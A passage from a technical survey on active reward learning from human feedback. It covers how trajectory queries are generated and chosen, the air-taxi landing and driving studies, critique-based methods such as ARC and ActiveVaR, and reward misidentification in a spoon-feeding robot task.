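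Both versions ask the rater a question in every round and wait for the answer, which is impractical with people. The improved algorithm collects a batch of trajectory pairs before asking anything, and closes the batch when the pairs would together add enough information. It then selects the most informative pairs from the batch, using a method from the statistical design of experiments. Several raters can answer at once. The driving study's search for information gain produced strange trajectories, but this selection can't, because it only filters pairs that the system has already generated.

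They tested these algorithms on a simulated cart balancing a pole, and used the task's real reward function to answer the comparisons. Over ten runs, all the versions performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with access to that reward. The basic algorithm used at most 150 comparisons per run, while ordinary reinforcement learning used the reward function about 4.9 million times. The version with batches and selected queries performed best and needed far fewer comparisons than the basic one. Balancing a pole is an easy task, though, and they say that harder tasks and real human feedback would be a stronger test.

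The guarantees also assume that the system can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function it samples. In each round of the cart experiment, the system ran 30 steps of proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm that is not guaranteed to find such a policy.

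## Solving for the behaviour each reward function prefers

After picking two weight vectors, the system must turn each one into a trajectory a rater can watch. This is an ordinary planning problem, because the system treats the sampled weights as the true ones during the calculation. The choice of solver depends mainly on whether the agent's possible states are few enough to list.

### Working backwards through a small model

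For a short list of states, the standard method is value iteration. It computes a value $Q_w(s,a)$ for every action in every state, which is the total reward the agent would earn by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. If the action leads to state $s'$, the value satisfies

$$Q_w(s,a) = R_w(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q_w(s',a').$$

If the next state is partly random, the second term becomes an average over the possible next states. The system starts with a guess for every value and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle. The policy then takes the action with the highest value in each state.

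Suppose a car can reach its goal by either of two roads, each with two stages.

| Road | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 discomfort, 1 delay | 3 discomfort, 1 delay |
| Right | 1 discomfort, 2 delay | 0 discomfort, 3 delay |

One sampled reward function gives a penalty of 0.8 for each unit of discomfort and 0.2 for each unit of delay. The planner works back from the goal, so it starts with the second stage, where the penalty is 2.6 on the left road and 0.6 on the right. The first-stage penalty is 1.0 on the left and 1.2 on the right, so a planner that looked only one stage ahead would turn left. Over both stages, the totals are 3.6 on the left and 1.8 on the right, so the car turns right. If another sample swaps the penalties for discomfort and delay, the totals become 2.4 on the left and 4.2 on the right, and the car turns left. The rater then compares a slow, smooth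 drive with a quick, rough one.

Value iteration suits street maps well. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a delivery robot, with each junction as a state and each outgoing street as an action.

### One aim behind every action

In the example, the first car accepts a slower start because the road ahead is smoother. Every action in a trajectory solved for one reward function serves the same aim, so a person who has watched the first half can often tell what the agent is trying to do and recognise the second half as a continuation of it. They can't do this with random movement, which has no such aim. This is the reasoning behind the remark about optimal and random trajectories in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, and Katz and colleagues give much the same reason in their driving study.

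Optimisation alone doesn't guarantee sensible trajectories. If every weight is zero, all trajectories earn the same reward, and random flailing is as optimal as anything else. If every state can have its own reward, almost any winding path is optimal under some reward function. Solved trajectories make sense to people because they are optimised for a short list of features that people recognise as worth caring about. A designer who chooses poor features loses most of this benefit.

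### The landing study

Katz and colleagues applied the whole procedure to air taxis. They wanted a model of how these aircraft will fly near the ground, so that engineers could test collision avoidance systems against it. Such models usually come from recorded flights. The model for manned aircraft used nine months of American radar data, with almost 400,000 encounters. Air taxis were not yet in service, so the researchers designed a method that relies on expert judgement instead of recorded flights.

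Their model describes an aircraft by its altitude (50 possible values), vertical speed (4), ground speed (15) and previous action (16), which makes 48,000 states. An action combines one of four vertical accelerations with one of four horizontal ones. The state includes the previous action because the reward function penalises jerk, the change in acceleration from one step to the next, and calculating jerk requires the previous acceleration.

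With 16 actions in each state, value iteration has to compute 768,000 values for each sampled reward function, which is manageable. But adding sideways position and sideways speed to the grid, with 15 values each, would multiply the number of states by 225, to 10.8 million.

Two of the five reward parameters, the landing reward and the penalty for backward flight, are fixed, so the system only has to learn the other three, which are all penalties. To encourage a soft landing, one of them penalizes speed below 50 feet. This penalty is proportional to the aircraft's speed divided by its height, up to a cap.

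For each query, the system solves for two policies, draws several starting states at random, and runs both policies from each one. The expert compares the two sets of plotted landings. Because the starting states are the same, any difference between the plots comes from the policies.

Katz and colleagues score each set of landings by its average reward, because some landings take longer than others. But value iteration, which produces the landings, maximises total reward. Because of this slight mismatch, the researchers had to tune the features further to preserve the trade-offs between penalties.

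In the experiments, a program answered the queries using a known set of true weights. Both the pair rule and the adapted Q-Eval came close to those weights after about 40 queries, but the pair rule did so sooner. After 80 queries, the belief about each of the three penalties was centred near its true value.

Katz and colleagues also made the program sometimes give the wrong answer at random. An error rate of 10% made little difference. At 20%, learning was noticeably slower, but the estimate was still close to the true weights after about 40 queries. At 30%, the estimate no longer approached them. They consider this a harsh test, because a real expert would mostly make mistakes on pairs that look alike, whereas the program was equally likely to get an obvious pair wrong.

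The system took up to 15 seconds to generate each query on a single desktop processor. The researchers estimate that an expert would need about 15 minutes to answer 40 queries, so up to ten of those minutes would be spent waiting. Solving for the two policies in parallel would shorten the wait.

These results show that the system can recover known weights from solved landings, but not that a pilot would find the landings realistic or answer as consistently as the program did.

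The expert also judges different policies from the ones the engineers would use. The queries show policies that always take the best action, but the finished model has to produce varied flights, so it picks actions at random, with a constant that sets how strongly it favours better ones. The expert never sees the effect of this constant, and Katz and colleagues suggest that future queries should show the randomised policies.

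### Improving a whole trajectory at once

A car with continuous steering and acceleration commands has no natural list of states, so the system can instead treat the whole series of commands as adjustable numbers. It simulates the drive and computes the gradient, which describes how a small change to each command would affect the total reward. It then adjusts all the commands together to raise the reward, and repeats.

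The driving study uses a method of this kind called L-BFGS, which also uses gradients from recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing, and so how far to move. The method needs a simulator in which the outcome changes smoothly with the commands. It produces one trajectory from one starting point, while value iteration produces a policy that covers every state.

The optimiser's main weakness is that it stops at the first trajectory that no small change can improve. A car behind a slower one might pass on the left, pass on the right or stay where it is, and each could be better than any slight variation on it. The result depends on the starting point, so Katz and colleagues run the optimiser from ten random ones and show the rater the best result. Ten attempts will all miss the best trajectory about 3% of the time if 30% of starting points lead to it, but 35% of the time if only 10%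 do.

Wilde and colleagues found that L-BFGS could return inferior paths in their driving simulations, so they added a table of paths computed in advance. After each L-BFGS run, the system scores every path in the table under the current weights and uses the best one if it scores higher than the optimiser's path. Because the reward is a weighted sum of a path's features, the system measures those features only once and can then score the path under any new weights with a few multiplications.

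Other motion planners also work. Tung and colleagues use CHOMP, a trajectory optimiser, for a robot arm carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and add the sampled reward to CHOMP's usual objective. Wilde and colleagues plan a mobile robot's path through a building by searching a lattice of possible movements. Their planner always finds the best path on the lattice in a reasonable time.

If neither a grid nor a gradient is practical, the system can train a policy by reinforcement learning. Tung and colleagues do this for a simulated lunar lander, using proximal policy optimisation. This option is the most widely applicable but also the slowest, because each sampled reward function needs its own training run.

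*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) avoids the repeated training by giving the weights to the policy as an input. Each training episode uses a new random set of weights, so a single policy learns to act on any of them. The robot searches simulated houses for an object while balancing five objectives, including speed, thorough exploration and safety. Training took 130 million steps across 10,000 houses, but afterwards the policy can produce behaviour for new weights without further training.

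The resulting behaviour only approximately matches the weights. Putting the most weight on exploring the house clearly made the robot explore more, but with the most weight on taking the shortest path, its path-efficiency score was almost exactly the same as with the most weight on exploration. The robot also found its target in only 50% to 68% of episodes, depending on the weights, so a rater would see many failed searches and might prefer one trajectory simply because it happened to succeed.

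### The driving study

Katz and colleagues showed solved trajectories to 15 licensed drivers to find out whether a neural network could learn an extra reward feature from each person's answers. They had written four features by hand: staying in a lane, keeping up speed, pointing along the road and avoiding the red car. They suspected that these were too few to describe how a particular person likes to drive.

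Each participant answered 100 queries, which the system chose and solved based on that person's earlier answers. They then answered 75 test queries, which were the same for everyone. The researchers made the test queries by drawing random pairs of weight vectors and solving for the behaviour for each vector.

For each person, they trained 40 networks on the first 70 of that person's 100 answers, kept the five that did best on the other 30, and averaged those five networks' accuracy on the test set.

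For 14 of the 15 participants, adding the learned feature made the reward function better at predicting the test answers, with gains of 2% to 21%. The exception was user 3. The four original features already predicted this user's answers better than anyone else's. The gains were largest for people whose preferences the original features described poorly.

The researchers examined one participant's network and found that it gave high values to driving straight ahead at a distance from the red car, especially just to the left of it. The network did not distinguish between being ahead of the red car and being behind it, because its inputs included the distance between the cars but not which one was in front. When the researchers added that information, the new network gave higher values to being ahead.

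This experiment tests the learned feature, not the method of generating queries. Every participant saw solved trajectories, so there is no comparison group, and the study didn't measure how easy the queries were to answer. The claim that solved trajectories are realistic depends on the argument about maximising a reward and on one pair of example queries, in which the solved trajectories look like driving and the ones built for information gain don't.

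### Solved trajectories against other kinds

A user study by Tung and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test with people. Their system samples many weight vectors, keeps a varied subset and solves for a trajectory from each. It then shows the rater the pair with the highest information gain. They compared it with two alternatives. One drew its pairs from random rollouts. The other imitated the usual practice of showing the agent's own attempts, using a single policy trained on the average of the belief with some random exploration added.

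Twenty-five people tried all three methods. They rated how easy it was to choose between the trajectories, and the median score was 6 out of 7 for the solved trajectories, 5 for the average-belief policy and 4.5 for the random rollouts. They also reported the least mental effort with the solved trajectories.

That is encouraging, but the system that produced the solved trajectories also redesigned the environment to make each comparison informative, by moving objects around the table or changing the surfaces of the streets. The random rollouts took place in randomly chosen environments, and the average-belief policy had a fixed one. The researchers tested solved trajectories without the redesign in simulation, where learning was slower or less accurate than with the full system. They didn't show that version to people, so the study doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from solving.

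Comparing the simulations with the user study suggests that solving matters more when the raters are people. In the simulated street task, random rollouts in random environments were the only alternative of this kind that did about as well as the full system. Tung and colleagues note that these rollouts didn't have to reach the goal, so their features varied more. This helps with a simulated rater, which can score an aimless route as easily as a sensible one. With people, the learned rewards had a median correlation with the true ones of 0.57 for the random rollouts and 0.78 for the full system. The comparison is loose, because each person answered only six queries per task, fewer than the simulated raters did.

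Solved paths can make a large difference even for a simulated rater. In Wilde and colleagues' mobile robot task, the robot crosses a building with 18 marked areas that the user may want it to seek out or avoid. An information-based query rule did very poorly when choosing among random paths, so the researchers gave it solved paths when they compared it with their own method. The same switch made no difference in their driving tasks. Simulated raters don't get confused, so the benefit in the building must have come from what the system could learn from the answers.

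### How solved trajectories go wrong

If the solver gets stuck on an inferior trajectory, the system can still update its belief correctly. The rater judges the trajectories on the screen, and the system updates from the features of those same trajectories, so the update is valid even if neither is optimal. But the query is worse, because the rater may see a car crawl along behind another for no apparent reason.

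The system can check the solver by scoring both trajectories under both sets of weights. If either trajectory earns less than the other under the weights it was optimised for, the solver has missed a better one. Passing the check doesn't prove that either trajectory is optimal.

Near-identical pairs are a more common problem. In the driving study, the researchers computed the best trajectory for each participant using only the four original features, and 14 of the 15 were almost indistinguishable. Wilde and colleagues' mobile robot had between 5 and 32 distinct solved paths, depending on where it started and finished. With five paths, two weight vectors drawn independently at random will share a best path at least a fifth of the time.

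The system can detect such a pair before showing it to the rater, because the two lists of features will be almost the same. Tung and colleagues avoid most such pairs by solving for several trajectories first and then choosing between them. The system can again use information gain to choose, but only among trajectories that are each the solver's best attempt for some plausible reward function. This takes more computation, because the system has to solve for every candidate instead of two, and do so again for each environment it considers.

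A pair can also differ in too many ways. *Active Inverse Reward Design* points out that if two reward functions differ on many features, some differences will favour one behaviour and some the other, which makes the overall choice hard. It suggests letting the person adjust the weights of a few features and watch how the behaviour changes. The paper tested this only with simulated people.

If the designer leaves out a feature, the solver isn't rewarded for behaving well in that respect. The resulting failures are usually visible in the trajectories, as with the backward flight in early tests of the landing study. A missing feature can also make the learned reward function predict new answers badly, however many queries the rater has answered. This is less visible, and it happened for some of the drivers before the network added a feature.

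A feature can also be in the reward function but absent from the scenes the rater sees. *Active Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. If the best ticket during training is always a daytime flight, choosing it doesn't show how much the user dislikes flying overnight. No solver can fix this while the scene stays the same, since the behaviour that would reveal the preference never occurs. Redesigning the environment can help. If a delivery robot's usual streets are all paved, Tung and colleagues' system can change some of them to grass in simulation and ask about the changed streets.

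Finally, even a perfect solver can produce absurd behaviour if the sampled reward function is absurd. Wilde and colleagues drew their simulated users' weights at random and noticed that some were irrational. With a negative weight on heading, for instance, the car earns reward by not following the road. The driving study excludes this case by allowing only positive weights, but that isn't enough to keep the car moving forwards.

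User 13 chose many backward trajectories, so the system must have offered them often. By the end, the best trajectory for the reward function inferred from the four original features started by reversing. Katz and colleagues don't say why user 13 made these choices. The participant may have preferred reversing, chosen carelessly, or thought reversing was the less bad option in each pair.

The collision avoidance formula suggests one way such trajectories could arise. For two cars in the same lane, the penalty is $e^{-3d^2}$, where $d$ is the gap between them. The penalty is 0.47 at a gap of 0.5, which is about three lane widths, and 0.05 at a gap of 1. If a sampled reward function puts nearly all its weight on this feature, a car behind the red one can get more reward by backing away from it. A rater would recognise the aim of getting away from the other car, but few people would call it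 good driving.

Once a rater picks such a trajectory, the belief shifts towards reward functions that explain the choice, and these can produce more trajectories like it. A designer who already knows that cars shouldn't reverse down a motorway can add a fixed penalty for reversing, as the landing study did for backward flight.

### One rollout or several

A single rollout is enough if the agent always starts in the same state and the environment is deterministic. In the driving study, the red car follows the same path every time, so a second run of the same commands would look identical. The landing study needed several rollouts because the policy was meant to look realistic from many starting points, and one good landing could be due to a convenient starting altitude and speed.

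Showing several rollouts also reduces the effect of luck on the rater's answer. Suppose a rater who sees one rollout from each of two policies picks the right policy 67% of the time. If they judged five such pairs independently and went with the majority, they would be right about 79% of the time. Hwang and colleagues build on this idea with group comparisons, in which a person compares two groups of trajectories made with different weights. One group might be consistently cautious and the other consistently quick.

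They tested group sizes of one, two and five with real people. In the table below, similarity measures how closely the learned weights match weights set by human experts, where 1 is a perfect match. The win rate is how often people judged that a trajectory made for a scenario suited it better than one made for a different scenario, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Trajectories per group | Comparisons | Trajectories watched | Similarity | Win rate |
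|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 0.588 |

Groups of two did best on both measures. They raised the win rate from 0.552 with single pairs to 0.650, the 17.8% improvement that Hwang and colleagues report. This took half as many answers but the same amount of watching, since every condition involved 100 trajectories. If watching takes up most of the rater's time, groups of two save little of it. But they get much more out of that time, since single pairs reached a similarity of 0.897 only after 500 comparisons, or 1,000 trajectories.

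Some of the difference may come from how the system learned from the answers. For single pairs, it looked for the weights that best explained all the choices. For groups, it also ruled out some of the possible weights after each answer. The weights it learned from single pairs were highly concentrated, scoring 0.8 on an index of inequality. On the ordinary version of that index, 0.8 is the highest possible score for five objectives and means that one objective has all the weight. Using the same learning method for both would have made the test fairer.

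Hwang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for groups. They treat a person as preferring a group if it wins more than a set fraction of the individual pairings. With a threshold of two thirds, they calculate that groups of five keep the chance of choosing the wrong group below 5%. But in the hardest case the proof allows, each pairing favours the right group only about 67% of the time, so the right group wins at least four of the five pairings only 46% of the time. In about 49% of comparisons neither group reaches the threshold, and a system that followed this rule strictly would have to record a tie.

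The number of rollouts to show depends partly on how the rater views them. An expert can take in a dozen landing curves on one plot almost as quickly as a single curve. But a robot's search through a house can last 500 steps, and a rater comparing two groups of five would have to watch ten such searches before giving one answer.

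## Asking for a critique of one trajectory instead of a comparison

A comparison produces one verdict on two whole trajectories. Cui and Niekum object that each trajectory may go wrong in a different place, which makes the pair hard to rank. One delivery robot might take the direct route but scrape a doorframe, while another clears the doorframe but overshoots the table. The rater's choice doesn't show whether it was based on the route, the doorframe or the table. Credit assignment is the problem of tracing an overall verdict back to particular actions.

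Showing shorter segments makes this easier but has its own drawback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts that full trajectories can cause credit assignment problems that segments avoid. It compares full trajectories anyway, because choices simulated from the summed rewards of short segments don't match the choices people make. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes either-or preferences as ambiguous and noisy in practice, and replaces them with freeform ones.

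In Cui and Niekum's method, Active Reward learning from Critiques (ARC), the rater sees a single trajectory and marks the points where it turns from good to bad or back again. Each mark labels every action up to the next mark. The rater doesn't need to understand the robot's controls. Cui and Niekum suggest that a robot in trouble could contact a remote call centre for help. In earlier methods, people had to name the best action in an isolated state, which is hard to do without seeing what came before.

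### From marks to a belief

ARC builds on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a distribution over reward functions from examples of good behaviour. Cui and Niekum extend it to learn from bad examples too. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the value that value iteration gives to action $a$ in state $s$ under reward function $R$. The probability that the rater labels the action good or bad is

$$P(\text{good} \mid R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q_R(s,b)}}, \qquad P(\text{bad} \mid R) = 1 - P(\text{good} \mid R),$$

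where the sum runs over all the actions available in that state, and $\alpha$ sets how much the system trusts the labels. Suppose a robot has four possible moves, worth 2, 1, 0 and 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the best move has a 61% chance of a good label and the second-best has 22%. With $\alpha = 3$, the chances are 95% and 5%.

The system multiplies the probabilities of a critique's labels to get the probability of the whole critique. It then draws reward functions from the belief by Markov chain Monte Carlo, the random walk described earlier, and keeps only every 20th sample because neighbouring samples are nearly the same.

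The formula assumes that the rater labels an action good only if it is the best one available in that state, and bad otherwise, even if the robot is still making progress. A rater who marks the point where the robot takes a wrong turn might leave the rest of the trajectory marked bad, although the robot may take the best available action at every step after that. ARC would treat those labels as evidence against a sensible recovery, so the rater's instructions have to make the rule clear.

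The formula also handles ties badly. If two moves are equally good, it gives each at most a 50% chance of a good label, although an accurate critic would always call both good. A reward function that correctly values both moves equally therefore gets less credit for a good label than one that wrongly favours the labelled move.

### Choosing which trajectory to show

ARC chooses the trajectory whose critique should change its belief the most. It begins by estimating the value of a label for one action. The system works out what its belief would be after a good label and after a bad one, and measures how far each differs from the current belief using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It then weights each change by the probability of getting that label:

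$$G(s,a) = P(\text{good})\,D(\text{belief after good} \,\|\, \text{belief now}) + P(\text{bad})\,D(\text{belief after bad} \,\|\, \text{belief now}).$$

Both probabilities are averages over the sampled reward functions, weighted by the belief. The weighting matters because an unlikely label would change the belief a lot. Suppose there are only two candidate reward functions, A and B, and an action has a 95% chance of a good label under A and a 5% chance under B.

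| Belief in A now | Label | Chance of label | Belief in A afterwards | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Good | 50% | 95% | 0.495 |
| 50% | Bad | 50% | 5% | 0.495 |
| 95% | Good | 90.5% | 99.7% | 0.040 |
| 95% | Bad | 9.5% | 50% | 0.830 |

When A is already much more likely than B, a bad label would change the system's belief about 20 times as much as a good one, but the chance of a bad label is less than 10%. The expected gain is 0.115, compared with 0.495 when A and B are equally likely. If the system didn't weight each label's gain by its probability, it would keep querying actions whose labels it could already predict.

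Cui and Niekum's printed pseudocode doesn't quite match their equations. It computes each label's probability from a belief already updated on that label, which counts the label twice. In the last two rows of the table, this would cut the weight on a bad label from 9.5% to about 5%, so anyone implementing ARC should follow the equations.

With more than a few candidates, the system has only samples from each belief and no formula for the divergence. It estimates the divergence from the distances between neighbouring samples, which are larger when the two sets are farther apart.

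The gain of a whole trajectory is a discounted sum over its actions:

$$G(\text{trajectory}) = \sum_i \beta^i\, G(s_i, a_i), \qquad \beta = 0.9.$$

To score a later action, the system assumes that every earlier action received its expected label. Estimates for later actions depend on more of these assumptions, so they are less reliable, and the discount gives them less weight. In an eight-step trajectory, the last action counts for 48% as much as the first.

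The system can't score every possible trajectory, because four moves give 65,536 sequences of eight steps. Building the trajectory greedily, by adding the most informative action at each step, would take less computation. Cui and Niekum rejected this because the resulting trajectory can have any shape, including oscillation between states, and people would find it unnatural and hard to evaluate. The robot can oscillate if the most informative move from one cell leads to its neighbour and the most informative move from there leads back.

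ARC instead draws its candidates from the optimal policies of the sampled reward functions, scores each one and shows the best. Each candidate therefore has a single aim, like the solved trajectories in the driving and landing studies. ARC may give up some information by considering only these candidates. Cui and Niekum argue for this choice but don't test it. The critic in their experiments was simulated, so the experiments could not have shown whether people find such candidates easier to judge.

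### Results with a simulated critic

The main experiments used gridworlds, in which a robot moves up, down, left or right on an 8×8 grid of cells. Each cell has a random set of features with random weights. Cui and Niekum ran 100 experiments each with 8, 16, 32 and 48 features. A program labelled the trajectories using the optimal policy for the true rewards.

They compared ARC with two alternatives. One showed the critic randomly chosen trajectories. The other was active sampling, a 2009 method by Lopes, Melo and Montesano, which finds the states where the right action is most uncertain and collects a demonstration of it in each. It collected eight demonstrations per round to match ARC's eight-step trajectories.

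Cui and Niekum expected active sampling to learn more per round because a demonstration shows which of four moves is right, while a bad label rules out only one. After four rounds, ARC's policy loss (how far the learned policy falls short of the best one) was about midway between those of the two alternatives. After 12 rounds it was very close to active sampling's, and lower on the grids with fewer features. ARC estimates information gain from its current belief, so its choice of queries improves as the belief becomes more accurate.

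The case for ARC is stronger when methods are compared by labelling effort than by number of rounds. An eight-step trajectory needed two segmentation points on average, which gave the system eight labels. With 48 features, ARC had a lower policy loss than both alternatives for the same labelling effort.

However, Cui and Niekum assumed how much effort each kind of feedback takes and did not measure it. They counted a segmentation point, a demonstration and a single label as one unit each, and a repeat of an earlier answer as a tenth of a unit. By this count, an average ARC round takes about two units and a round of active sampling takes up to eight. But the ARC count includes only the segmentation points, and the rater has to judge all eight actions to know where to put them. Marking a segmentation point would have to take four times as much effort as giving a demonstration for the two rounds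 to take the same effort. That seems possible if the rater has to replay the trajectory to find the exact step where it went wrong.

The random layout of the grids probably hurt ARC's performance, since the quality of the robot's moves can change from one cell to the next. Cui and Niekum expect real tasks to have more structure and so fewer of these changes. If a task still produced many short fragments, the system could subtract a penalty from a trajectory's score each time the expected label changes.

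In a second task, a simulated robot learned where to put an object on a table relative to two others. The task had 32 features, such as being one step to the left of object A, and the robot could move in eight directions or stay still. Cui and Niekum ran 100 trials with each of four reward functions. The first query was random, but the second and third were mostly near the high-reward positions, where the system could quickly learn which features mattered. After five rounds, ARC had lower policy loss and less uncertainty about the reward function than both alternatives.

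They give two reasons for this stronger result. First, the task was small, so a few labels were enough for roughly accurate estimates of information gain. Second, one of the reward functions made several actions equally good in some states. Active sampling couldn't obtain all of these actions from its demonstrations, whereas ARC could propose any of them and have it labelled good.

### When the critic makes mistakes

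Cui and Niekum also added noise to the labels at rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, on grids with 16 features. At 40%, lowering $\alpha$ from 100 improved the results. With a high $\alpha$, a single wrong label can nearly rule out the true reward function. For example, if the best of four moves is worth 0.05 more than each of the others, an $\alpha$ of 100 implies only a 2% chance that the label is wrong.

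But a lower $\alpha$ is a poor model of a careless critic. At an $\alpha$ of 10, the same move, the best one available, has a 65% chance of a bad label. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, every move has a 75% chance of a bad label, because the probabilities of a good label must sum to one across the four moves. A critic who labels 40% of actions wrongly would still call the best move good 60% of the time. A fixed error rate, like the 10% that Christiano and colleagues use for comparisons, would describe that critic better.

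People's mistakes would probably also follow a pattern. A rater who reacts slightly late will place each boundary one step late. With two boundaries in eight steps, a quarter of the labels will then be wrong, all of them next to a boundary. Cui and Niekum planned a study with people and a mobile robot, but they would first have to design an interface for it.

### The cost of computing a query

ARC takes a long time to choose a trajectory. For every action in every candidate, it runs the Markov chain twice, once with a good label added and once with a bad one. Each step of the chain changes the reward function slightly and solves for the best policy again, because the formula for the labels uses $Q_R$. The solver starts from the previous policy, which saves time, but an eight-step candidate still requires 16 chains. In these gridworlds, the sampler converged within 12,000 samples when it had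 full information. At that length, scoring one eight-step candidate would require solving about 192,000 decision problems.

In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) timed ARC on 8×8 grids with 48 features. One round took 866 seconds, so 15 rounds would take about 3.6 hours, not counting the rater's time. They also describe ARC's inference as sequential and impossible to run in parallel. The steps within a chain and the actions within a candidate do have to run in order, but separate processors could score different candidates, because one candidate's score doesn't depend on the others.

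Their own method, ActiveVaR, asks for the same kind of critique but needs less computation to choose the trajectory. It uses the sampled reward functions to estimate how much reward the current best-guess policy might lose from each starting state, and takes the 95th percentile of that loss as a near-worst case. It then runs the policy from the state where this value is highest and shows the rater the resulting trajectory.

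ActiveVaR took about 0.01 seconds per round. Brown and colleagues describe the speedup over ARC as three orders of magnitude, but their timings imply nearly five. ActiveVaR did better than random queries, though ARC learned more from each critique. When a person is waiting, it is usually better to show a slightly less informative trajectory immediately. ARC's extra computation makes more sense if critiques are very hard to get or the rater answers only once a day.

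ActiveVaR also has a stopping rule. The designer sets an acceptable loss, such as 5% of the best possible reward, and the queries end when the estimated loss for every state falls below it. ARC's information gain doesn't work well as a stopping rule. In a small example with single-action queries on a 5×5 grid, Cui and Niekum's estimate of the best query's gain rose from 4.28 to 5.29 over four rounds, while the policy loss fell from 60% to zero. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this mismatch by defining information gain in terms of whether the learned policy is good enough, and proves a guarantee for the result. But its queries require full demonstrations, so the person has to be able to do the task.

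### When a critique suits the task better than a pair

A critique is most useful when the system can't produce two comparable trajectories. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, a robot's starting conditions or even its task may change from one attempt to the next, and a rater can't easily say whether fetching a cup went better than opening a drawer. But they can say where each attempt went wrong. A critique also avoids near-identical pairs.

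A critique of one trajectory is less suitable when the rater's preference is about a trade-off. In the earlier example, a comparison shows the rater both the slow, smooth drive and the quick, rough one. A rater who sees only the rough drive has to know that the smooth road exists, and roughly how slow it is, to call the turn onto the rough road a mistake. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly note that a rater who judges one item at a time has to keep a consistent standard without another item to compare against. They also report a warning that, with a related type of feedback, people tend to label short-term actions that are easy to judge and fail to convey what they want in the long run.

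*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a type of feedback that needs no absolute standard. The person picks the best segment of a given length from one trajectory, and the system treats this as a choice among all segments of that length. This still locates the good behaviour, but it gives less information than a full critique, because the best segment of a terrible trajectory may also be terrible.

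Another option is to keep the pair and also ask for a reason. In *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), the rater picks one of two clips and can add a written comment. For example, a rater might prefer one clip but comment that the robot passes too close to a group of people. A language model extracts the feature and the complaint from the comment, and the system finds the part of the preferred clip where the distance to people was smallest. It then lowers the learned reward for that part while still learning from the overall choice. The rater can still compare two clips and doesn't have to mark where the problem starts and ends, but the system can only locate complaints about features that the designer has listed.

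A system could also choose the type of question as it learns. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) estimates the information gain of several types, including a comparison of two trajectories and a good-or-bad verdict on one. When every type cost the same, the system asked for a demonstration first in three of four simulated tasks, and then mostly for comparisons. When a comparison cost 10 and a verdict cost 5, it asked for more verdicts. The system divides information gain by the logarithm of the cost, so a comparison had to be only 43% more informative than a verdict to be chosen, even though it cost twice as much.

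Fitzgerald and colleagues assumed those costs, and a program answered the queries instead of a person. The candidate trajectories also consisted of random actions, which a person might find as hard to judge one at a time as in pairs. Judging a whole trajectory also has the same credit assignment problem as comparing two. ARC's critiques turn a few marks into several labels, so they might compete better with comparisons, but Fitzgerald and colleagues didn't include them as an option.

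## Including bad and unfamiliar behaviour on purpose

ARC's critiques, like the comparisons in the landing and driving studies, use only trajectories that are optimal for some plausible reward function. This saves people from judging nonsense, but it limits what the system can learn. If every drive the rater sees is competent, the answers show how the rater weighs speed against leaving plenty of room, but not how bad the rater thinks a crash is. The learned reward function's score for crashing is then only a guess, so a policy trained on it might crash.

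When the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparing two trajectories without collisions gives no direct evidence about the collision feature's weight. The feature has the same total in both trajectories, so its weight drops out of $w \cdot (\Phi(\tau_a) - \Phi(\tau_b))$.

Having little evidence about an option can be as dangerous as having none. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) analyses data that cover high-reward options well and low-reward options poorly. Estimates for the poorly covered options have large statistical errors, and some training algorithms overfit to these errors. Suppose 50 bad options each appear in one comparison with a good option, and raters choose the wrong one 10% of the time. About five of the bad options will win their comparison, and the chance that all 50 lose is only about 0.5%. Because an optimiser searches for the highest score, one mistaken win may be enough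 to make it select a bad option.

### A spoon behind the head

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward network for a simulated robot arm that feeds a person with a spoon. The training data was 52,326 comparisons, which a program answered using the true reward. The network predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in only 60% of episodes, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward.

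In most training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network therefore learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, instead of a lower absolute distance. As a result, the learned reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the person's head. The held-out comparisons came from the same kind of trajectories, so they couldn't reveal the mistake.

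These data already included plenty of bad behaviour. Tien and colleagues generated the trajectories with an expert policy whose share of random actions ranged from 0% to 100%. Random movement often spills the food but rarely takes the spoon behind the head. Adding arbitrary failures to the queries is therefore not enough, because an optimiser may find other failures.

Tien and colleagues also tested a simulated rater who skips bad pairs, like the one in *B-Pref*. The resulting reward network was at least as accurate on held-out comparisons as one trained with a perfect rater, but it led to a far worse policy. Skipping had helped in *B-Pref*. One likely reason is that the *B-Pref* agents kept producing new behaviour for the rater during training, while Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons in advance.

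### When the objection matters

Solving for the best behaviour is a partial defence. If the learned reward function gives too much reward for a spoon behind the head, the optimal trajectory puts the spoon there, and the rater can reject it. Tien and colleagues' training data contained no such trajectories. But solving exposes only mistakes that can be reached from the query's starting state and that the solver finds. It also does little to establish how bad the worst outcomes are.

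The objection is strongest for flexible reward models. Tien and colleagues found that the larger of two networks was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the states that the trained policy visited. Simplifying the problem often helped. For example, removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance on a task where an arm reaches for a target. In a task where a robot scratches an itch, more data and a larger network both failed, but adding an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched led to a much better policy.

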